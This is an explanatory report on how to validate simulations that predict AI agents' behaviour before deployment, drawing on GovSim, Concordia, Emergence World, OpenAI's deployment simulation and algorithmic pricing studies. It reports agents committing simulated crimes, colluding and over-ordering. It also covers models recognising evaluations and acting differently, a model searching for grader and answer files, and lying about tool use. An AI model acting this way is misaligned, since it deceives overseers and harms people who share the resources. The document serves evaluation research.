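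Deployed agents can do harm in ways the simulation doesn't include. The ExploitGym agents, for example, coordinated through messages that nobody had meant them to exchange. In GovSim, an agent can hurt the others mainly by naming a large catch. A deployed purchasing agent might also cancel a colleague's order, mark its own as urgent or write to the supplier directly. An agent that hoards in one of these ways would appear perfectly restrained in a simulation that lacks them. The firm can list every permission its deployed agents will have, add a harmless dummy version of each one the simulation lacks, and record every attempt to use it.

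The length of the interaction matters because an agent's decisions depend on everything it has received so far, including other agents' messages, and a short simulation measures only the early decisions. In the network experiment with human players, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a measurement from only the first few rounds would have been too high. The firm can plot the orders week by week and continue the simulation until the curve has been flat for a while. It can also start some runs with months of past orders and disputes already in the agents' memory, which takes less computation than simulating those months.

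Simulated agents also usually get better information than deployed agents. They see the exact stock in one sentence, whereas deployed agents deal with late delivery notices, conflicting spreadsheets and emails in which the important number is hard to find. An agent that limits its orders when it knows the stock may over-order when it has to guess. To check this, the firm can give agents the messages from a past quarter, errors included, and compare their orders with those of agents that get a clean summary.

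A test can miss different problems depending on which co-players it uses. Testing one agent among scripted colleagues doesn't show what happens when all six agents run on the same model and fail in the same way, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". Suppose a garbled delivery notice has a 1% chance of making an agent over-order. Six agents that reacted independently would all over-order on the same notice one time in a trillion, but six copies that always react alike would do so one time in a hundred. Testing only copies, however, doesn't show how they will treat a supplier's agent that runs on another model. The firm needs some runs in which all six copies read the same messages, and others that include agents running on different models.

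Real stakes belong on the Gradient Institute's list, which omits them. Experimenters often pay human players so that their choices have consequences. An AI agent keeps no money in either setting, so the difference for it is whether its instructions and messages describe a game or a working factory. A model might exploit others in a game, where nobody gets hurt, and act with restraint in a factory. If it identifies the game as a test of its character, it might instead act with restraint there and exploit others in the factory.

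A small trial with real consequences and firm limits can check for this. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes one for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office and chooses the prices, stock and suppliers. Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, caps its spending and requires human approval for bank transfers. Since these limits can block an action before it does harm, the testers record what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves.

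Some differences will remain after all these checks. Reid and colleagues, who recommend testing in stages from simulation to full deployment, suggest allowing for them with a safety factor. The evaluator multiplies the simulated failure rate by this factor, using a larger one the less the simulation can be trusted. Reid and colleagues don't say how large it should be. If no run fails, multiplying the observed rate would still give zero, so the firm should instead multiply the highest failure rate that is still plausible given its runs. After 50 clean runs, that rate exceeds the firm's 5% limit even before it is multiplied, but after 299 it would stay within the limit with a factor of five.

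### Unfamiliar scenarios and partners in the Concordia contest

Developers can improve an agent's score by tuning it to the scenarios and partners in the test. Machine learning researchers usually address this by keeping part of the test secret. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference that tested cooperation this way, using the Concordia library.

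Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. The scenarios came from five situations: merchants haggling over prices, friends trying to agree on a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating a defence against raiders, and reality show contestants playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The teams practised on published scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 others the teams hadn't seen.

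Each agent played in two kinds of group. In resident mode, copies of it formed the majority and a few outsiders joined them. This tested whether a cooperative group keeps cooperating when someone doesn't. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to work out the others' conventions.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than the baseline, a "rational agent", and most of the others did about as well or worse. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Each requirement for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

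Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suspect that the teams had tuned their agents to those scenarios. If so, modest changes were enough to expose the tuning, since the secret scenarios were new versions of the same five situations, with different places, times and numbers of players. Some also included uncooperative partners, which may explain part of the drop. The test's design is more useful than the average score of 0.426, which is weak evidence about current models because it comes from one small 2024 model that sometimes failed to produce relevant output.

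The purchasing firm could copy this approach at low cost. Someone who doesn't write the agents' instructions would prepare scenarios and keep them secret. In resident runs, five of the firm's agents would share the warehouse with one agent from a supplier. In visitor runs, one of the firm's agents would join five from elsewhere.

### Why a more realistic simulation can be harder to calibrate

Several of these checks make the simulation more realistic but also more complex. Reid and colleagues point out that a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any particular one. Calibrating a simulation means setting its adjustable values so that it matches the system it represents.

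The plain warehouse has three such settings: the starting stock, the weekly delivery and the number of chips each factory needs. The firm can look them all up. If it adds late deliveries, urgent orders and emails from worried factory managers, it also has to know how often deliveries are late, whether delays come in clusters and how managers write when they are worried. Ten extra settings with three plausible values each give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible warehouses. The firm may have only last quarter's 13 weekly stock figures to tell which of them resembles its own. Many could fit those figures and still give different predictions of what will happen once orders go out without anyone approving them.

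This problem is older than language models. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recall mathematician John von Neumann's quip that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. They also argue that broad realism is neither achievable nor desirable, because a model needs only the accuracy its purpose requires. A detail is worth adding if it could change the firm's answer and the firm has the data to set it.

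### Emergence World and longer, richer simulations

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a simulated town where ten agents live for weeks. The town has more than 40 locations and New York's actual weather, and the agents have more than 120 tools, internet access and live news. They keep diaries, vote on proposals and have to earn energy to survive. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers say this kind of simulation is the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world.

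In 2026, Emergence AI ran five such towns for 15 days. They had the same roles and rules but different models.

| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town ended after about four days |
| Mix of models | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten survived |

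The mixed town is the best argument for this approach. Agents running on Claude committed crimes there, including theft and intimidation, but committed none in the town where every agent ran on Claude. A short test of Claude alone could not have revealed this. The result also suggests that certifying one agent as safe doesn't establish how it will behave among others.

The crime totals are less informative than they look, partly because they depend on how long the agents lived. Fortune (2026) reported 183 crimes and extinction in Grok's town, in contrast to Claude's stable democracy. Gemini's total was almost four times Grok's, but its agents also lasted almost four times as long. If all ten agents in each of these two towns lived until its end, both towns had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. GPT-5-mini's two crimes are weak evidence of restraint, since its agents failed even to do what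 they needed to survive. Gizmodo also noted that the experiment doesn't seem to define "crime."

Each model's figures come from a single run. Emergence AI reports that the overall pattern was the same in several runs, but doesn't say how many there were or how much their results varied.

The richness of the simulated towns also doesn't match any particular deployment. The agents' tools included "punch", "intimidate" and "commit arson". The towns had no overall goal, and agents that didn't earn enough energy died. A purchasing agent has an assigned job and different tools, so a 15-day town simulation is not obviously closer to the warehouse than a five-minute game about chips. Longer simulations help if the deployed agents will also interact for a long time, and extra tools help if the deployed agents will have them.

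Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models, but it concludes that formally verified safety architectures, meaning controls with mathematical proofs of what they prevent, must become a foundation of autonomous AI. It didn't test such controls in any of the five towns, so the results can't support this conclusion.

### Evaluation awareness

A simulation that matches the deployment in every respect discussed so far can still give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves as the testers seem to want.

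Language models can recall famous games from their training data, which contains many descriptions of them, often with the results and the moral. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, noticed that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to rely on memorised game theory instead of reasoning about the payoffs given, so they wrote "other player" and called the two moves A and B. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the moves green and brown for the same reason. A model may still recognise a renamed game from its payoffs.

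Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, measured how often models can recognise an experiment. They audited 42 studies that use groups of language models to simulate people, and judged them by six principles whose initials form the name:

- **Profile:** the agents differ in background, character or values.
- **Interaction:** they respond to what other agents do and not to statistics that the researcher supplies.
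- **Memory:** they carry their experiences from one round to the next.
- **Minimal control:** their instructions don't tell them to show the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** they don't know what the experiment is about or how researchers will judge it.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory.

Eight of the 42 studies did not make enough of their set-up available to assess. Zhou and colleagues report that 90.7% of the remaining 34 broke at least one of the six principles. They also write that only three studies met all six, which would mean that 31 of the 34, or 91.2%, broke at least one. GovSim did not meet the profile and unawareness principles.

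To test whether models are unaware of a simulation's purpose, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were shown the instructions from each study and asked what the simulation was for. They were right in 47.6% of cases, and all five identified the purpose of GovSim. This shows that they can recognise the experiment when asked, but not that they think of it while choosing how many fish to catch. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well recognise more.

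Results can change when agents recognize the experiment they are in. One of the audited studies had agents decide who was whose friend or enemy, and tested whether groups of three would become "balanced" by settling into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", as the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory predicts. When the agents received the full list of relationships, as in the original study, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues hid the list, so that agents had to infer relationships from conversation, and gave them distinct personalities, the share fell to 34.4%. Part of this drop comes from the personalities, but making agents interact without the other changes had almost no effect.

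Breaking the principle of minimal control can produce a result just as easily. In a simulation of fake news, agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. With this instruction, 56% of agents believed the news, compared with 33% without it.

The principles need some adjustment for agents that represent AI systems. Six purchasing agents without distinct personalities would break the profile principle, but they are what the firm will deploy. An instruction to order sparingly is also legitimate if the deployed agents will receive it. Zhou and colleagues limit the full set of principles to claims about people and defend simple models as a way to study mechanisms. Unawareness matters whether the agents represent people or AI systems, because a deployed agent normally has no reason to think it is in an experiment.

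### Comparing talk of tests in evaluations and in real use

Developers can look for evaluation awareness in what models write. Reflection AI had another language model read Beam's reasoning and answers and count how often Beam mentioned being tested, both in its safety evaluations and on prompts based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. If a model mentions being tested much more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, the evaluations probably look artificial, and good behaviour in them may not carry over to deployment.

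Beam mentioned tests about as often in most of the safety evaluations as in the ordinary conversations. The exception was the evaluation with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Reflection AI had expected a higher rate there because Beam sometimes remarks that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may help it resist. The WildChat conversations used in the comparison took place with other systems, so they may differ from what Beam's own users ask and from the long tasks it performs as an agent. The company could fix this weakness after release.

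A more serious limitation, which Reflection AI acknowledges, is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model recognises every evaluation but says so in only 2% of them. In real conversations, it wrongly suspects a test 2% of the time and always says so. The model then mentions being tested at the same rate in both settings, so the comparison finds no difference. Equal rates therefore don't rule out a problem, though a large gap is evidence of one.

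An agent's actions can also suggest that it recognises a test. In a separate test of its ability to design DNA fragments, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, tests or expected answers. The purchasing firm could look for similar searches in its logs. It could also give its agents the same decision in two versions, one with an invented company, round numbers and a scoring rule, and the other with the names, figures and typing errors of real orders. If the agents order more in the realistic version, the firm shouldn't trust their restraint in the artificial one. Even if the orders are the same, the agents may have recognised both versions as tests.

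### Why matching totals does not establish a mechanism

A simulation can match real totals even if its agents follow different rules from the real ones, though researchers often defend simulations by pointing to such matches. In one version of the warehouse example, each of the six purchasing agents orders the 100 chips its factory needs every week. In another, each orders the average of what the other five ordered the previous week, with all starting at 100. Both groups order exactly 600 chips every week, so comparing totals cannot distinguish them.

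Now suppose one agent mistakenly types an order for 160 chips one week. In the first group, the total returns to 600 the next week. In the second, the five others order 112 each and the agent that made the error orders 100, for a total of 660. The total stays at 660 from then on, because averaging spreads the extra chips among the agents without removing them. The warehouse loses 40 chips a week and is empty after 15 weeks.

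Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in real data from their network experiment. The AI group's cooperation curve was close to the human one, but the AI group did not follow the same rule as the humans. The averages matched partly because the researchers had picked the closest of nine models.

On a second network, in which players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, even the variation among individuals was about right, with cooperation rates having a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among the agents and 16 among the people. But the agents' rule was still wrong, because after cooperating in one round, their likelihood of cooperating again typically differed from people's by 36 points for the same share of cooperative neighbours. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the group's curve followed the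 human one more closely, with a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.62, and the typical error in the rule fell to 23 points.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. They compared three small language models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival who had played single-round, two-person games. There were 121 games with different payoffs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each model played every game 20 times. Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for standard game theory, which assumes perfectly rational players. On average, Llama cooperated 40% of the time and people 48%.

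The two studies don't contradict each other, because Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared only group averages, and players in a single round have no earlier moves to react to. The human averages also combined several rules. The researchers behind the original experiment had sorted its players into five types:

| Type | Share of players | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | the other player can't end up ahead |
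| Pessimist | 21% | cooperating has the better worst case |
| Optimist | 20% | cooperating has the better best case |
| Trustful | 17% | always |
| Undefined | 12% | at random |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, only the trustful players and about half of the undefined ones cooperate, giving a cooperation rate of 23%. A hundred identical agents that each cooperate with a probability of 23% would match that rate. But if the payoffs change so that a lone cooperator earns more than either of two defectors, the pessimists cooperate too and the human rate rises to 44%, while the identical agents stay at 23%. Llama matched human behavior much better than such agents would, because it responded to the payoffs. Matching average cooperation rates in 121 games is much better evidence than matching the rate in one, though it doesn't show that Llama contains anything like the five types of player.

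The figure of 0.89 is also the best result after much adjustment. Cera Palatsi and colleagues revised the instructions repeatedly until the models gave plausible answers, and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. When they simply asked Llama for its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The other two models matched people less well. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have preregistered a fairer test, for which Llama has played 320 new games that people had not yet played, so nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the human results.

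### Two views of the method

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models have made social simulation more trustworthy. Their article is the journal version of *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, which reviewed 35 studies and found that many used ratings of believability. Older simulations used a few simple rules, which were unrealistic but easy to understand. Statistical models can't show how individual choices add up, but researchers can fit them to data. In their view, simulations with language models often have neither advantage. Nobody can say why a model gave a particular answer, the answer may change from run to run, and a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may be something the model learned from published studies.

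Larooij and Törnberg think validation is possible, and they propose a minimum standard for it. Researchers should validate the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is supposed to inform, use human data or experiments registered in advance as evidence, and report results from several runs. One person classified all 35 studies, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation. This makes their judgement of individual studies less certain, but it hardly affects their argument about what validation requires.

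Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. Their argument is about what researchers could develop, and they define such simulations by the goal of producing data accurate and verifiable enough to use like data from human participants. A simulation that fails Larooij and Törnberg's standard wouldn't reach this goal either, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely researchers are to reach it. People can play the registered games to test the predictions, and accurate predictions would support the optimists.

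## Comparing simulated predictions with behaviour in use

An evaluator can test a forecast about an AI system by recording what the simulation predicts, then deploying the system and counting what it does. This directly tests predictive validity, and it can reveal differences between simulation and real use that nobody thought to check for. Such tests matter more as models get better at distinguishing evaluations from real use, a trend that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*.

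### Making a forecast that can turn out wrong

The purchasing firm could proceed in six steps:

1. Choose an outcome that the firm can observe both in the simulation and in the warehouse, such as the share of orders above 110 chips.
2. Fix the measurement. The firm writes one query that counts these orders in the simulated log and in the real one. It also decides which weeks to include and how to treat cancelled orders.
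3. Record the forecast, with its date, where the project team can't change it. Suppose the simulation puts the share at 2%.
4. Deploy on a small scale, for example for one quarter, with a human buyer who can still block an order.
5. Compare the forecast with the count.
6. Publish the error, whatever its size, together with the forecast and the query.

The six agents place 78 orders in a quarter, so a forecast of 2% large orders means one or two. If the log shows four, or 5.1%, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.6. But a pilot of this size can reveal only large errors. Even if the true rate is 2%, four or more large orders would occur by chance in about 7% of quarters, and more often if one agent's large order prompts others.

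The firm should also record a baseline forecast that needs no simulation, such as the rate at which its human buyers exceeded 110 chips last year. If the baseline is just as accurate, the simulation has not improved the prediction, even if its own forecast was close.

### From simulation to monitored deployment

The firm can move from the simulation to the warehouse gradually. Reid and colleagues describe four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last.

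| Stage | What is real | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | The agents | Six agents share an invented stock of chips |
| Sandbox | The agents, their tools and realistic data | The agents work in a copy of the ordering system, and their orders go nowhere |
| Pilot | Everything, on a limited scale and with extra safeguards | The agents order real chips for one quarter, and a buyer can block an order |
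| Monitored deployment | Everything | The agents order without approval, and the firm watches the log |

The firm can use each stage to forecast results in the next, which gives it three comparisons instead of one and makes errors easier to trace. If large orders are rare in the simulation but common in the sandbox, the likely cause is the sandbox's messier data or real tools, since nothing is at stake in either stage. Reid and colleagues treat such a discrepancy as a reason to investigate before moving to the next stage.

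They also warn that the closer supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once people step back. If the buyer blocks an order for 150 chips, the warehouse stays full and the other agents never have to react to a shortage. The firm should therefore count attempted orders as well as completed ones, as in Beam's vending trial. It could also let the agents order without approval for the last few weeks of the pilot, keeping enough spare chips in a separate store to prevent a stoppage.

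### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most complete published example of this kind of forecasting is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers start from real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A separate model with fixed grading instructions then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content, invented facts and lies about tool use. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that contain it. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

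Williams and colleagues applied this to the releases after GPT-5, up to GPT-5.4, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they decided in advance to measure the second and third weeks after release. The choice of weeks matters because a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

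They compared the method with two alternatives. The first was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts to judge new releases, but they cover only disallowed content. The second was to assume that misbehaviour rates would not change. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the right direction in 84% of cases. The table compares the simulation with the difficult prompts on the categories that both cover.

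| Correct predictions of direction | Deployment simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

In the first row, three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test could not detect a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

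Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast can get a high correlation just by telling common misbehaviours from rare ones, and some are hundreds of times more common than others.

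The comparison with "no change" is more demanding. These are four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

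The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. But it predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, would become much rarer. Calculator hacking instead became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

To compare the two methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed count. If a forecast puts the rate at $p$, and $K$ of $N$ replies show the misbehaviour, the score is

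$$-\frac{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N},$$

and a lower score is better. The simulation beat "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Among the misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it had the smaller error in 8 of 11.

The average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, since a frequent event contributes more to this score than a rare one. If the fabricated facts category had been excluded, the simulation would have come out ahead. The overall result therefore can't be assumed to hold for all 20 categories, though this isn't a reason to drop fabricated facts, which was the most common of them.

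Williams and colleagues' records are as useful as their figures, because the paper gives the results at each stage and readers can follow what changed. They registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates wrongly, as 74 instead of 267.7 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies. The error had made a forecast of "no change" look worse than it was, and correcting it moved the simulation from slightly ahead of that forecast on average to slightly behind. Neither difference was statistically significant.

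### Separating environment error from input error

A wrong forecast is more useful if the evaluator can find out why. Williams and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. Environment error arises when the replay differs technically from real use, for example because a search tool responds differently. Input error arises when users write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one.

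To separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the environment, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after its release. Because these inputs came from real use of the model, any difference between the replay's rate and the real rate had to come from the environment. They then compared this replay with the original one, which had used conversations with GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same environment, so the difference between them had to come from the inputs.

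The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 30 of every 100,000 real replies. Replaying its own conversations gives a rate of only 10 per 100,000, so the environment cuts the rate to a third. Replaying its predecessor's conversations gives 15, because users used to ask more of the questions that lead it to fabricate. The forecast of 15 is half the real rate, but if an engineer fixed only the environment, the forecast would rise to 45, which is too high.

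For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since corrected.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the result of an action depends on the state of files and databases at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then had to pick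 the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

The purchasing firm would need similar records, such as the stock, pending deliveries and messages at the time an agent placed each order. If it saves only the orders, it can't reconstruct the situation later.

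OpenAI doesn't expect its deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Because the same graders produce both the forecast and the real rate, the forecast would still look accurate if they missed half of all lies in both. More importantly, the main study tests single replies in chat, and even the coding sessions involve one agent working for one person. The simulation therefore does not measure cooperation among agents, and its accuracy is no evidence that cooperation scores are predictive.

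### Which events to count

The procedure carries over if the firm can find events in its logs that mean the same thing in the simulation and in use. Three kinds of event are good candidates.

| Event | How it appears in the warehouse | Divide by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken commitment | An agent orders more than it promised a colleague | Promises made | Promises are in ordinary language |
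| Overuse of a shared quota | An agent orders more than its share without a recorded need | Orders placed | Someone other than the agent has to record the need |
| Harm to a third party | The supplier has to rush or cancel a delivery because the agents changed their orders | Deliveries | The evidence may be in the supplier's records |

The third column matters because agents can also lower a count by creating fewer occasions for the counted behaviour. An agent can avoid breaking promises by making none, for example, so the firm should publish the number of promises along with the share that the agents broke.

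Overuse is the easiest of the three to count, since it needs only numbers. Finding broken commitments means reading the messages, and when there are thousands of them, the judge will probably be another language model. Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge against people on a representative sample, and repeating the check whenever the task, the agents' model or the judge changes. The check has to be strict if broken commitments are rare. Suppose agents break 10 of 1,000 promises, and the judge finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the promises they kept. It will report about 20 broken promises, about half of which were actually kept. A person should therefore review every case the judge flags, plus a sample of those it doesn't.

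It's also better to count what agents do than the reasons they give because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its action. If an agent orders 150 chips and explains this as a precaution for the good of all six factories, the comparison should still use the 150-chip order.

### Why replay fails when other agents react

Replaying old records works only if the events leading up to a decision would have been much the same with the new model. In their first experiments with chat, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. In a group of agents, though, each agent's order changes what the others see and do the following week.

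Suppose that two factories share a warehouse, and that their old agents never over-ordered. The new model over-orders in 5% of weeks as long as neither agent has done so before. Once either has, both over-order every week from then on. A replay puts the new model into the old agents' records, which are peaceful, and finds a rate of 5%. In use, both agents get through a week without over-ordering with a probability of $0.95^2$, or about 90%, so the peace rarely lasts. Over 13 weeks, the average rate of over-ordering is

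$$1 - \frac{0.95}{13}\sum_{t=1}^{13} 0.95^{2(t-1)} \approx 45\%.$$

The replay accurately predicted how the new model behaves in a peaceful week, but it did not test the model in any other kind of week.

The firm can get a better forecast by starting the simulation from real situations in its records and letting all the agents continue from there. It should first test this with the old agents, checking whether the simulated weeks resemble the weeks that actually followed. This test is the counterpart of replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, and it requires no new deployment. If the simulation can't reproduce what the old agents did, the firm has no reason to trust it about the new ones. Even if it can, the new agents may react to each other in ways the old ones never did, which only a pilot with several of them will reveal.

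### Simulated collusion and real petrol prices

Economists have studied a similar problem with pricing software for years. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without being told to collude, the programs learned to cooperate at customers' expense by keeping prices above the competitive level and punishing a rival that cut its price. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) uses the term "algorithmic collusion" for programs that learn collusive pricing without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge.

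Whether the result applies to real markets depends partly on which algorithms sellers use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports simulations with two sellers and several other types of algorithm. Prices stayed above the competitive level only when both sellers used UCB (upper confidence bound), which favours options that might still turn out to be good. With the other algorithms, prices ended up close to the competitive level. Prices had settled after 250,000 rounds, which would take more than 28 years at one price change an hour.

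The early simulations also left out the people who decide whether to use the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. In one group, whose members could hand over pricing entirely, prices were higher at first but fell in later games as participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm and undercut its prices. Fewer and fewer chose to use it. The paper notes that the experiment may understate the danger, since firms that expect such software to be profitable would use it more. Predictions from a warehouse simulation without factory managers could likewise be too high or too low.

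The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, using signs such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals (described in a research review, *Algorithmic collusion*, 2021). Stations that do badly might be more likely to adopt the software, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to isolate the effect.

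Profit margins rose at stations with competitors but not at local monopolies. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all of them had adopted the software. In the working-paper version, Assad and colleagues estimated the rise at 9% for stations with competitors, and at 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted.

The lack of a gain for monopolies is more informative than the size of the effect, because software that simply set prices more skilfully should have helped them too. But higher margins don't prove that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation did. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents a model in which simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise the price level even though the sellers are competing. The petrol stations also used different software from the simulation, and nobody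 had recorded a forecast for the German market. The field evidence therefore makes it more plausible that pricing programs can weaken competition, but it doesn't validate any particular simulation.

It also shows that a pilot can mislead when only one competitor uses the software. An evaluator who had put the software into one of two competing stations would have found no change in margins, and might have approved it for both. The purchasing firm could make the same mistake by trying its new agent in a single factory. Its pilot needs at least one stage in which all six agents are new.

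### Do people's choices in games predict their conduct?

Behavioural economists have studied the same question in people for longer and with more data. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people at the London School of Economics. On one day, the participants played seven games about sharing, trust and contributions to a common fund, with real money. On another day, a research assistant made a staged request as each participant left the laboratory, asking them to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to one of two charities or to the laboratory.

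Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Decisions were fairly consistent across games, with 32 of 48 correlations between them significant. A robustness audit would therefore have found a stable disposition, but one that was useless for predicting behaviour outside the games, such as lending someone a phone.

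The study could easily have missed weak relationships, though. Each situation involved between 44 and 73 people, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The journal version, by Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), adds a review of earlier research, in which 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which means that behaviour in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour in the field.

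Later studies have found two ways to improve on this. The first is to make the game resemble the situation it is supposed to predict. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) started with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. They changed it step by step until it resembled a request for a donation, and compared what participants gave in each version with what they later gave to a charity collector on campus.

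| Version of the game | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the money goes to another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| The money goes to a charity | Slightly lower | 0.14 |
| Players also have to earn the money first | About 0.58 | –0.04 |
| They also decide face to face | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 is unusually high for two separate pieces of behaviour. But the changes did not make the game any better at predicting who would respond to an email about volunteering, and donations had almost no correlation with interest in volunteering (0.02). The realistic game had become a good test of giving to a collector but not of generosity in general. Having people earn the money produced most of the improvement and replacing the student with a charity produced none, which was not an obvious result.

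The second way is to measure more often. A single choice depends partly on mood and circumstance, and this noise weakens any correlation. If $R$ stands for reliability, meaning the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, the standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{game}} \times R_{\text{field}}}.$$

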